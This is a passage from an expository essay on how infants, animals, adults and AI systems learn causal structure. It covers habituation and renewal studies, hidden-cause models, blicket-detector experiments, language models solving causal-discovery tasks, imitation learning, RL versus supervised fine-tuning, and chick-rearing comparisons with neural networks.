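The infants' data could not have told them which correlation to ignore, since each held throughout the displays they saw. The older infants must have brought a preference with them, probably from months of handling objects. As the three explanations for Coloured MNIST showed, some such assumption is unavoidable when the data fit several accounts. This one is sensible for wheels, but it would mislead an infant about a light switch, whose function is to change something on the ceiling. (Children can discover that by pressing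 it.)

This conclusion partly depends on infants not reacting. Madole and Cohen used habituation, in which researchers repeat a display until the infant loses interest, then change it. An infant that looks for longer has noticed the change, but one that doesn't may have missed it, or noticed it and not cared. The same ambiguity affects Grama and Wijnen's test with new words, which measured how long infants kept looking towards a flashing light while sentences played.

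When looking times differ, the direction can be hard to interpret. Infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new, and researchers often accept either as evidence of learning. A chance difference in either direction can therefore produce a positive result.

Studies also exclude many infants from their results. Grama and Wijnen tested 65 and kept 29, dropping 18 for crying, fussing or tiredness, 6 for looking too briefly, and 12 for medical or technical reasons. The share lost to fussing was typical for this method. Infants who stay calm through two minutes of nonsense words may learn differently from those who don't. Each of the 29 also contributed at most eight test trials.

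### Memories that depend on the crib

The developmental psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier measured babies' memory by their kicking rather than their gaze. She ran a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile hanging over the crib, so that the mobile moved whenever the baby kicked. Babies a few months old learn within minutes to kick more. Days later she put the baby back under the mobile with the ribbon unhooked. Kicking well above the baby's original rate showed that it remembered the mobile.

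Some of her experiments used cribs with a patterned lining, which had no effect on the mobile. Six-month-olds who trained with one lining and saw a different one a day later kicked no more than before training, even though the mobile was the same. Babies who saw the original lining again kicked vigorously, so the memory was still there, but babies in the changed crib couldn't retrieve it. Three-month-olds could retrieve the memory with a new lining after one day but not after several.

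An unfamiliar setting disrupted six-month-olds' memory less when they had trained in several settings. Varying the mobile had a similar effect. Three-month-olds who had trained with a single mobile generally didn't kick for a different one the next day, but those who had trained with a new mobile at each session did.

The babies have reason to be cautious. If a baby has only moved the mobile in one crib, the evidence fits "kicking moves the mobile" and "kicking moves the mobile inside yellow cloth" equally well, and only trying a second crib can show which is right. A baby who has succeeded in three different cribs has better grounds for trying in a fourth.

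Rovee-Collier's groups were often very small, sometimes only five or six babies, so any single comparison could easily be due to chance. The evidence for context-bound memory comes from many such experiments, though one laboratory ran a large share of them.

### Fears that return in another place

Adult animals depend on context too, particularly when they have to unlearn something. Mark Bouton, a psychologist who studies conditioning in rats, showed this with a simple procedure:

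1. In one box, a tone comes before a mild electric shock until the tone alone makes the rat stop pressing a lever for food.
2. In a second box with a different smell and floor, the tone sounds repeatedly without a shock until the rat ignores it. Psychologists call this *extinction*.
3. Back in the first box, the tone sounds again, still without a shock.

The fear comes back in the third step, which is called the *renewal effect*. It also comes back, though usually more weakly, in a third box where nothing has ever happened to the rat, so leaving the place of extinction is enough to bring it back. Bouton concluded that extinction adds a second memory rather than erasing the first, and that the rat retrieves the second memory mainly where it formed.

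A rat that has learned to fear the tone in the first box also fears it in the second, but if it then learns in the second box that the tone is safe, it still fears the tone in the first. One plausible reason is that the rat does not need to use the context while the tone has only one meaning. Once the tone has been followed sometimes by a shock and sometimes by nothing, the box is the best clue to which will come next. Caution may also play a part, since a rat that wrongly expects a shock loses less than one that wrongly expects none.

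Renewal matters for treating phobias, because a patient who loses a fear of spiders in a clinic may feel it again at home. Carrying out extinction in several places might prevent this, but results with rats are mixed. Gunther, Denniston and Miller found in 1998 that it reduced renewal, while Bouton and colleagues found in 2006 that it did not necessarily do so. Renewal resembles the return of bad behaviour in inoculated language models when the training instruction was restored, though there is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

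### Inferring a hidden cause

Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed in 2010 that the rat infers that hidden causes produce events and keeps a separate memory for each cause. In their account, the box is one clue to which cause is active, and the shocks are another. The rat must also decide when events are strange enough to require a new cause.

Harhen, Budiono and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Inference in Complex Environments Improves From Childhood to Adulthood*, give this type of inference in two formulas. Before seeing the new evidence D, the learner gives each possible cause k a probability of

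P(k) = n_k / (N + α) if k is a known cause, or α / (N + α) if it is a new one.

Here n_k is the number of earlier episodes that the learner has put down to cause k, N is the number of all earlier episodes, and α expresses how ready the learner is to assume something new. After the evidence, the probability becomes

P(k | D) = P(D | k)·P(k) / Σⱼ P(D | j)·P(j),

where the sum runs over all the candidate causes.

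Suppose a rat has had ten sessions in which 95% of the tones brought a shock, and attributes them all to one cause. With α = 1, the old cause has a probability of 10/11 at the start of the next session, and a new cause has 1/11. A tone without a shock has a probability of 0.05 under the old cause and an assumed 0.5 under a new one. After one such tone, the two explanations are equally likely, since 10 × 0.05 = 1 × 0.5. After two, the new cause is ten times as likely. From then on, the rat stores most of what it learns in a new memory, and the fear memory stays nearly intact until something, such as the smell of the first box, suggests that the old cause is back.

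If α were zero, the rat could never infer a new cause, so it would have to revise the old one and the fear would fade permanently.

The account also predicts that if the shocks become rarer little by little, the rat should revise the original memory, because no session looks different enough to need a new cause. Once the old cause predicts a shock on only 70% of tones, it is still six times as likely as a new cause after a tone without a shock. Gershman and colleagues tested this in 2013 and found that fear returned less in rats whose shocks tapered off than in rats that went through ordinary extinction. It also returned less than in rats that received the shocks in the reverse order, so the extra shocks alone can't explain the result. This prediction is better evidence than the model's fit to older experiments, because anyone can choose α and the other numbers to suit known results.

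James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert applied similar reasoning to human movement in 2021. In experiments on this kind of learning, a person moves a handle while a robotic arm pushes it sideways, and learns to push back. In their model, every memory changes in proportion to the probability that its context is active. If a person thinks a new context is ten times as likely as the old one, the memory for the new context receives ten times as much of the correction. The model also implies that someone who seems to learn very quickly may only have recognised an earlier context and returned to its memory.

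### One category or several

Harhen and colleagues used their version of the model to compare 252 people aged 8 to 25, who played a computer game in which they dug for gems on a series of planets. The first dig on each planet yielded about 100 gems. Each later dig yielded about 80% as many gems as the one before it on rich planets, 50% on neutral planets and 20% on poor planets. Nobody told the players that there were three types, and a planet's appearance didn't indicate its type. Players could keep digging or spend time flying to a new planet, which was of the same type as the last one 80% of the time.

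A player who treated all planets alike would leave the rich ones too early. After digs of 100 and 83 gems, a player who expected each dig to yield 50% of the previous one, the average across all planets, would predict about 42 gems next, while a player who recognised the planet as rich would predict about 66.

Children's choices mostly fitted a model with α = 0, which allows only one category, while adults' choices mostly fitted a model with α = 0.2, which allows several. Among children, the one-category model had an estimated probability of 0.83 of being the more common best fit. The several-category model had a probability of 0.88 among adults but only 0.66 among adolescents. People of the same age varied a great deal, and the rank correlation between age and how much better the several-category model fitted was 0.22.

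However, children slowed down as much as adults when the type of planet changed. They had apparently noticed the difference but didn't use it in their choices. They may have been unable to use it, or they may have had no reason to, because the game was designed so that both strategies earned about the same. On rich planets, children left at close to the best moment, while adults stayed too long. The study therefore shows that people of different ages represent their surroundings differently, but not that children earn less as a result. Harhen and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis, and they excluded another 45 people, most of them for very fast responses or extreme strategies.

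### When several causes act at once

Adults with good models still learn false links, partly because causes rarely act one at a time. Suppose a person takes a pill for a headache and uses an ointment for a rash, and both clear up. This observation contains two true links, pill to headache and ointment to rash, and two spurious ones, pill to rash and ointment to headache. Most people would ignore the spurious links because of what they know about pills and ointments.

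A preregistered experiment with 100 adults tested whether meaning helps in this way. Participants ran an imaginary factory where they built a robot from two parts, and that robot then produced a second one. Each part of the first robot always caused a particular part of the second, but participants saw only the two complete robots. For half of them, each part caused one of the same kind, so antennas produced antennas, while for the others it caused one of a different kind, so antennas might produce arms.

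When cause and effect were of the same kind, the players' choices depended more on the true links relative to the spurious ones. Their scores also depended less on how often they had practised a particular product, as one would expect if they had learned separate links rather than whole robots. But they did no better than the other group with new combinations of parts. The groups also did not differ in their resistance to spurious links, as estimated from a model of each player's choices. No group had meaningless parts, so it's unclear how much meaning helped the first group and how much it misled the second.

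In computer simulations of the same task, spurious links did more damage when causes worked through several steps, because each false link led to others. Simulated learners that ignored the spurious links did well no matter how many steps there were.

People also see causes where there are none. Psychologists who study such *illusions of causality*, among them Helena Matute, often show volunteers the records of 100 imaginary patients, 80% of whom recover whether or not they take a drug. If 80 patients take it, 64 recover after taking it and 16 recover without it. If only 20 take it, 16 recover after taking it and 64 recover without it. The drug has no effect in either case, but volunteers tend to rate it as more effective in the first, apparently because they see 64 recoveries follow the drug instead of 16. Volunteers who can decide for themselves who gets the drug often give it to most of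 the patients, which makes the illusion more likely.

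## Experiments comparing acting with watching

The volunteers who gave the drug to most of their patients could have learned whether it worked by giving it to half of them and comparing recovery rates. Choosing actions well produces better data, but acting might also help in other ways, such as by keeping the learner alert. To separate these effects, experimenters pair a learner who acts with one who receives the same evidence without acting.

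### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them two at a time in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other around. Both saw much the same scenery, but only the walking kitten could link what it saw to its own steps.

Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", where glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour.

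In a 1970 follow-up, each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it was carried. It later passed the cliff test when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but failed when it used the other. A general fear of moving can't explain the failure, because the same kitten could pass the test using one eye.

Held found a similar pattern in adults wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. They adapted after walking around, but not after someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Steering the wheelchair themselves didn't help either, which suggests they had to learn how the view changes with each step.

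Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted as well with passive movement as with active movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. So did kittens that could drive a small cart by lifting their heads. Held and Hein's passive kittens may have failed to learn because they paid too little attention. Walking still seems to be a good way to learn to see depth, but it is probably not the only way.

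### One test that separates two causes

Psychologists often study how people find out which of several objects causes an effect with the *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000), where even some two-year-olds used an object's effect on the machine, and not its colour or shape, to decide whether it was a blicket. Children rarely called an object a blicket if it had accompanied the music without causing it.

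Suppose that one object in five is a blicket and that any blicket always starts the machine. Someone puts objects A and B on it together, and the music plays. At least one of them must be a blicket, so the chance that B is one rises from 20% to about 56% (0.2/0.36). Repeating the test a thousand times would not change this figure, because A and B would still always appear together, but testing A alone would. If the machine stays silent, B must be a blicket. If it plays, A is a blicket, which is enough to explain the earlier music, so the chance for B falls back to 20%.

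Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik showed children both versions in 2004, and the children called B a blicket more often when A had failed by itself. Beaton and Benton (2024), in *Dancing on the ceiling*, point out that the children may have become less confident that B was a blicket when A worked, or only more confident when A failed. In a better control, A and B start the machine together, and then an unrelated object, C, starts it alone. Compared with this control, five- and six-year-olds judged B less likely to be a blicket after A worked, but four-year-olds did not.

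In Beaton and Benton's own experiment, with 59 children, four-year-olds judged B less likely to be a blicket only after learning that two blickets fill a meter further than one. That lesson makes the problem easier, because if A alone fills the meter as far as A and B together, B adds nothing and can't be a blicket.

The logic is the same whoever moves the objects, provided that the move is a real intervention. In *A theory of causal learning in children*, Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) describe how one's own actions can fail to be real interventions. In their example, someone drinks wine on certain nights to find out whether it keeps them awake. The experiment fails if the thought of experimenting makes them too nervous to sleep, if a worried spouse has secretly filled half the bottles with grape drink, or if each night's result affects whether they drink the next night.

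### Toys that leave a question open

Children may notice when evidence is ambiguous even if they know nothing about experimental design. Schulz and Bonawitz, in *Serious fun* (2007), showed 64 preschoolers a box with two levers, a pop-up duck and a pop-up puppet made of straws. For 16 of the children, the evidence was confounded because the child pressed one lever and the experimenter pressed the other, always at the same moment, and both figures popped up. The other 48 also saw each lever work alone, so they could tell which one raised the duck.

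The experimenter then left the child to play for a minute with this box and a new one. Children usually prefer a new toy, and most of those who had seen the levers work separately reached for the new box first. Those who had seen the confounded evidence spent more time on the old box. The three groups that saw the levers separately differed in how often the figures appeared and in whether the child pressed a lever alone, so neither of these explains the result.

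Of the 16 children with confounded evidence, 12 pressed each lever by itself during play, compared with 31 to 50% in the other groups. This is weaker evidence of deliberate testing than it seems, because these children played with the box for longer than the others, and a child playing with two levers will eventually press each one alone. The children's choice of which box to play with is stronger evidence. Schulz and Bonawitz didn't check whether the children learned which lever did what, and many of the children were visitors to a science museum.

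### Actions that make a difference

Ambiguity is not the only thing that could guide exploration. An explorer who simply sought surprises might get stuck in front of a television showing static, which is always new and teaches nothing. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, propose that children also look for *empowerment*, meaning outcomes that vary and that vary with what the child does. Its measure is the mutual information between actions and outcomes,

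I(A; O) = Σ p(a, o)·log₂[p(a, o)/(p(a)·p(o))],

where a is an action, o an outcome and p a probability.

They tested the idea on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using three imaginary machines that change the size of stars. Each machine has three slots. In the first machine, every star comes out the same size whichever slot it goes into. In the second, a star put into the large slot comes out large, one put into the medium slot comes out medium and one put into the small slot comes out small. In the third, stars come out in random sizes. If someone uses the slots equally often, the choice of slot carries log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the star's final size on the second machine and none on the other two.

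When asked to make an extra-small star with a newly added slot, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the second machine's new slot, compared with 33% expected by chance. About half the children and three quarters of the adults wanted to keep that machine for work. For play, children split almost evenly among the three machines. They may have found the random machine interesting, or they may have had no clear preference.

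The participants in this experiment learned how the machines worked by watching a narrator use them. Toddlers can also learn from other people's actions. According to Yiu and colleagues, two-year-olds who see a hand push a toy car into a block, which turns on a light, will push the car into the block themselves. If the car moves with nobody touching it, they look towards the light, expecting it to turn on, but don't try to make that happen. They have evidently learned the correlation but don't treat it as something they can use. By about four, children do act on such correlations. So young children can learn a cause by watching, but at first they seem to need to see somebody act.

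### Rules that need two causes

Some effects need two causes at once. A microwave oven, for example, runs only if it is plugged in and someone presses the button. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily people of different ages accept this kind of rule.

In the second of their experiments, some participants first saw a machine that started only when two particular objects were on it together. Then everyone watched the same ambiguous tests of new objects:

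- D failed three times alone, and E failed once.
- D and F together started the machine twice, and D, E and F together started it once.

If one blicket is enough to start the machine, F started it alone, but if the machine needs two, D is probably a blicket as well. After training with a machine that needed two blickets, 92% of four- and five-year-olds called D a blicket, compared with 25% of adults. When asked how to start the machine, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. Children who had seen a machine that needed only one blicket never chose several, so the others weren't choosing several objects regardless of their training. The answers about starting the machine also make it unlikely that adults merely used the word "blicket" more strictly than children did.

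Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group expected beforehand. Suppose an adult gives a two-cause rule a 5% chance, a child gives it 40%, and the evidence favours it by ten to one. The adult's estimate rises to about 34% and the child's to 87%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting estimates. The adult would do better than the child if nearly all machines needed only one cause, but worse in this laboratory.

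### Explorers, observers and proposers

The adults in that experiment could only watch. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether they would manage better if they chose the tests. They recruited 306 adults aged 22 to 35 and gave them a similar machine on a screen, with four objects, some of them "nexioms". Under the single-cause rule any nexiom starts the machine, and under the two-cause rule it needs both. There were three groups of 102, half of each group with each rule:

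- *Explorers* tested any objects they liked and stopped when they felt ready.
- *Observers* each watched the tests and results of one explorer.
- *Proposers* each suggested tests of their own but received the results of one explorer's tests.

Afterwards everybody picked out the nexioms and chose between the two rules. With the two-cause rule, the shares of correct answers were:

| Group | Exactly the right objects | The right rule |
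|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Explorers also did best with the single-cause rule, though all three groups found it easier.

Each pair saw the same results, so better evidence can't explain the explorers' lead over the observers. With 51 people in each group, the 24-point gap in finding the objects has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so there is probably a real difference, but it could be much smaller than 24 points. The 13-point gap in choosing the rule could be due to chance.

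One plausible reason explorers did better is that they chose tests to answer their own questions. An explorer who is wondering whether B or C is the second nexiom will test A with B, but an observer who suspects D may learn little from the result. The explorer also stops testing when he or she feels sure, and the observer may still have doubts. Observers may also have concentrated less, as the passive kittens perhaps did.

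The proposers' 12% is about what people would achieve by picking two of the four objects at random (17%), and far below the observers' score. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests helps little unless people see the results of those tests. That seems right, but the condition may also have misled the proposers. Someone who proposes A and B and then sees the machine start, because the explorer tested C and D, could easily draw a false conclusion. The published description does not specify how clearly proposers saw which objects had produced each result. Their low score is therefore poor evidence about the effect of passivity, and the observers are the better comparison.

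The experiment also doesn't show that exploring removes the adult bias found in 2014. The explorers ran almost ten tests on average with the two-cause rule, then chose between two rules that the experimenters spelled out. The adults in 2014 saw a handful of events and had to think of the second rule themselves. Even the observers chose the right rule 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

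### Why two-cause rules take more tests

Samiei and colleagues measure how much information each test provides by counting the explanations that still fit after it. Each of the four objects may or may not be a nexiom, and there are two possible rules, which gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 explanations. A test that reduces the number from N₀ to N₁ provides log₂(N₀/N₁) bits.

A smaller version shows why the two rules differ. Suppose the learner knows that exactly two of the four objects are nexioms, which leaves six pairs and two rules, or 12 explanations. The obvious first test is A alone:

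1. If the machine starts, any nexiom must be enough and A is one of them. Only three explanations remain, a gain of 2 bits.
2. If it doesn't start, nine remain, a gain of only 0.4 bits.

Under the two-cause rule, a single object never starts the machine, so the learner always gets the smaller gain. Testing A, B and C one by one would rule out the single-cause rule but leave all six pairs possible. Testing A and B together first is better. The machine would start under six of the 12 explanations and stay off under the other six, so the learner gains exactly 1 bit either way.

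The explorers seem to have discovered something like this. With the two-cause rule, they gradually moved from testing one object to testing two, and the most successful switched sooner. Explorers ran an average of 9.6 tests with the two-cause rule and 6.4 with the single-cause rule. Those who fully solved the two-cause problem averaged 11.2, which implies that those who failed averaged about six. Many may have failed because they stopped too early.

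### Language models as experimenters

Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, which could add objects, remove them and run tests. Each model had 24 trials per rule. The table counts a trial as solved if both the objects and the rule were right:

| Who explored | Two-cause trials solved | Single-cause trials solved | Tests per solved two-cause trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
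| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

The fair comparison for the models is with all 51 explorers. GPT-5 solved a clearly larger share of the two-cause trials than they did, with slightly fewer tests per success. The other five models did worse than people, GPT-5 mini only slightly. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the top human performers, but they selected those six people per rule for having solved the problem, so the group's accuracy is 100% by definition. The top performers did need fewer tests, 8.5 on average with the two-cause rule.

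The model trials cover only six arrangements of the nexioms, each repeated four times at a setting that makes the output nearly the same every time, so the 24 trials provide less evidence than 24 people would. The models chose their own tests in every trial. Without a group of models that only watched, we can't tell from this experiment whether choosing helped.

All six did worse with the two-cause rule. *Language agents mirror human causal reasoning biases* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described this weakness. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), it found that language models reliably identified single-cause rules but failed on two-cause ones, much as adults tend to. DeepSeek Reasoner fits this pattern best, with 24 successes on the single-cause rule and 8 on the two-cause rule. It is hard to tell whether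 such models are biased towards single causes or just stop testing too soon, since a two-cause rule needs more tests in any case.

Alderete and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, did not show this weakness and solved every standard trial with either rule. Their instructions named both rules from the start and allowed at least 50 actions, which made the task somewhat easier. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

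Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work for Amigo AI, therefore made the task harder by changing the rule without warning after the machine had started three times. They argue that language models need added software to revise their ideas when a rule changes. Yet Sonnet 4.5 without such software answered correctly in 79 of the 81 trials in which it saw the machine start again under the new rule. Most of its other errors came from stopping just as the rule changed, before it could see any contrary evidence. When the new rule was harder and required three objects, its accuracy after the change fell to 80% without the software but was 100% with it. When the right objects started the machine only 70% of the time, accuracy was between 73% and 77% with or without the software.

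### Learning to experiment by watching

Language models learn most of what they know passively, by predicting text that people wrote. GPT-5's developers also trained it by trial and error, so its success doesn't prove that passive training is enough. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues studied passive training on its own in 2023, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

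In one study, agents learned purely by imitation, from recordings of an expert working with small systems of linked variables. In each recording, the expert first changed variables one at a time to see what they affected, then used what it had found to reach a goal. The agents could act only in the test, where some of the systems contained causal links that had never occurred in the recordings. The agents experimented first, discovered the new links and used them.

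This is consistent with the proof that pooled images of coloured digits fit several causal processes, because the recordings contained the expert's interventions and the agents could make their own in the test. The agents had passively learned a procedure for finding causes, which they then applied to new evidence. A program with the same training but no chance to act in the test could not have discovered the new links.

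In a more complicated visual environment, the agents needed verbal explanations during training. With these, they could generalise correctly even from data in which several features always occurred together. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could learn a strategy of intervening from a few worked examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations and reasoning. Like varied environments, explanations can help a learner identify the feature that matters when the examples alone are not enough.

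So someone has to intervene, but the learner does not have to do it during training. The toddlers who copied the hand with the toy car learned in a similar way.

### When imitation copies the wrong cause

Imitation can also fail badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A program learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, which include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road.

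A program that makes this mistake can still score very well on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes in 5% of video frames and each braking lasts 20 frames on average. A program that brakes in the next frame exactly when the light is on now will disagree with the driver only when braking starts or stops. That happens in 0.5% of frames, so the program is 99.5% accurate on the recordings, including those held out from training. But when it drives the car, it will never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

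The light is a spurious correlation that holds while the human drives, but the program breaks it by taking over. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control problems and video games by adding the previous action to the program's input. The extra information made the imitating programs perform worse.

The researchers' remedy combines watching with a little acting. They train one network that can work with any selection of the input features, then test different selections, either by letting the program act and measuring its success or by asking the expert what to do in particular situations. A few such tests can show that the program should ignore the light. Recordings from a second driver with the same dashboard would not help, because that driver's braking would also turn on the light.

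Lampinen's agents avoided this problem partly because their recordings showed an expert gathering evidence and then using it, whereas recordings of skilled driving mostly show an expert who already knows what matters. Whether imitation works depends on which situations and actions the recordings include, and on whether some other signal predicts the expert's behaviour better than the expert's real reasons do.

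### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Language models are trained in ways that show a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) relies on imitation. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared the two methods in a 2025 paper whose title states its conclusion, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

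One of their tasks was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Another was finding a route through a city, with directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. Accuracy under the changed rules, using text alone, was:

| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
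|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Route finding | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

The supervised model had learned the old rules so firmly that it did far worse than before. But the gain from reinforcement learning in the card game was small. Chu and colleagues also had to do some supervised fine-tuning first to get answers in a usable format.

Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues replied later that year in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They argue that much of the failure comes from using the same instructions in every training example. If a king always counts as 10, a model can answer correctly without using the sentence that says so. The model in the original comparison had, in effect, seen only one environment. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions in training, supervised models followed new instructions well. Adding worked reasoning to the answers also helped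 with harder problems, such as games with five cards.

Another explanation concerns how much training changes a model. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models forget less than supervised fine-tuning did, at the same level of success on the new task. They attribute this to the model's learning from its own answers, which are already close to what it would normally produce. To check this, they took a simple problem and constructed supervised examples that taught the task with the smallest possible change in the model's behaviour. Training on these examples preserved even more of the old abilities than reinforcement learning did. In that case, the advantage came from the content of the answers, even though the model hadn't produced them itself.

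## Machines trained on the experience of children and young animals

The language models that searched for nexioms had trained on more text than anyone could read, while the adults had spent over twenty years handling real objects. When such different learners perform differently, the difference may come from how they learn or from what they learned from. Some researchers therefore train a machine on the input that a young animal or child received, so that any remaining difference should come from how the two learn.

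To train a machine on a young learner's experience, researchers need to know what the learner saw. They can raise an animal in surroundings so bare that a computer can reproduce them, or put a camera on a child's head.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent. Justin Wood of Indiana University hatched them in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with two screens. During the first week, each chick saw only one object, an image on a screen that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks become attached to such an object and stay near it, which is called *imprinting*.

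In the second week, one screen showed this object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle the chick was used to. On most trials, its image therefore matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, and a chick that simply compared images would have gone to the wrong screen.

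Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, report that the chicks scored 79% at the familiar angle and 69% at new ones, where chance is 50%. They then built a copy of the chamber in video-game software, let a simulated chick wander at random, and trained networks on 10,000 of the images it recorded. Each network saw one object from one range of angles, as a chick had. The most successful networks learned to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and differently to different images.

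To test each network, the researchers froze it and trained one extra layer on labelled images to tell the two objects apart. When the labelled images covered 10 of the 12 ranges of angles, the networks did at least as well as the chicks on the other two. When they covered only one range, the best networks still did about as well as the chicks.

The comparison is uneven because the networks received labels, whereas the chicks received none and didn't see the second object before their test. The networks also went through their 10,000 images 500 times. But if an animal takes in ten images a second, as the researchers assume, a chick sees 10,000 images in 17 minutes. The result shows that one object seen from a few angles provides enough information to learn features that work at other angles, but not that the networks learn as chicks do.

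The training data were also more closely matched than in a companion study, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021), where the networks trained on both objects from all 12 ranges.

### Learning from what comes next

These early networks were convolutional, a design that assumes from the start that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. Transformers make no such assumption, and many researchers expected them to need far more data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on 80,000 images from the simulated chamber. Their networks learned from the order of the images instead of from altered copies. For each image t, training minimised

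Lₜ = −log[(exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / Σₖ exp(s(t, k)/τ)],

where s(t, k) is the similarity of the network's responses to images t and k, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and τ is 0.5.

Suppose the batch contains the next two images and ten unrelated ones. If the network responds to all of them alike, the loss is −log(2/12) ≈ 1.79. If the similarity is 0.9 for the next two and 0.1 for the rest, the loss falls to 0.70. Since images a tenth of a second apart usually show the same object from slightly different angles, the network learns to link those views.

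The transformers also matched the chicks when given the same kind of extra layer trained with labels. Accuracy rose with the number of images, and larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones. Convolutional networks with the same time-based training did about 7% better, so their built-in assumption helped but wasn't necessary to match the chicks.

### Machines that act in the chamber

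All these networks learned from images that a simulated chick had collected. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead put 312 artificial agents in the simulated chamber and let them move around. The agents earned rewards for seeing something new or hard to predict, and received no labels.

All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. At new angles, 87% of the chicks reliably recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, whose image was the closer match. Motivation may explain part of this gap, since an agent rewarded for novelty gains little by staying beside a familiar object.

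A later experiment, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), removed that problem by rewarding agents according to how large the object appeared in their view. The task was also harder. Each chick or agent grew up with one rotating object that always appeared on the same background picture, then had to recognise it on other backgrounds. As with Coloured MNIST, the training data alone didn't determine which feature mattered, because both "approach the object" and "approach the background" fitted everything the learner had seen.

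The chicks recognised the object on every background. Nearly all the agents learned to approach it during training, but none recognised it reliably on new backgrounds. The simplest agents performed at chance even when both objects appeared on the familiar background, so they had apparently learned to follow the background and learned almost nothing about the object. Larger networks, memory, ten times more training and an artificial retina that responds to change did not make recognition on new backgrounds reliable.

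The researchers also gave some agents vision networks already trained on large image collections. Parts of these networks separated the object from its background, but the agents still followed the background. The Waterbirds networks had failed in much the same way.

Motion did distinguish the object in the chamber, because the object turned while the background stayed still. Garimella and colleagues suggest that newborn animals use motion to decide which parts of a scene belong together. This would be a built-in preference, like the older infants' preference for correlations within a single part of an object. The agents saw the same motion, but nothing in their training gave it special weight.

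The chicks may also have begun learning before they hatched. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina before birth or hatching, giving its visual system input before it has seen anything. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on 160,000 simulated images of such waves. The early layers became sensitive to the direction of edges, and the later layers came to group objects by shape instead of colour, though this may be partly because the waves lacked colour. A machine given only the input a chick receives after hatching therefore misses some of the chick's experience.

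### A model that separates appearance from motion

The *Zero-shot World Model* builds an emphasis on motion into the training itself. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The network receives all of the first frame, f₁, and a random 10% of the second, f₂, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. Training minimises the average of

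‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, visible part of f₂)‖²,

where Ψ is the network. Each frame is a grid of 32 by 32 patches, so the network sees only about 102 of the 1,024 patches in the second frame.

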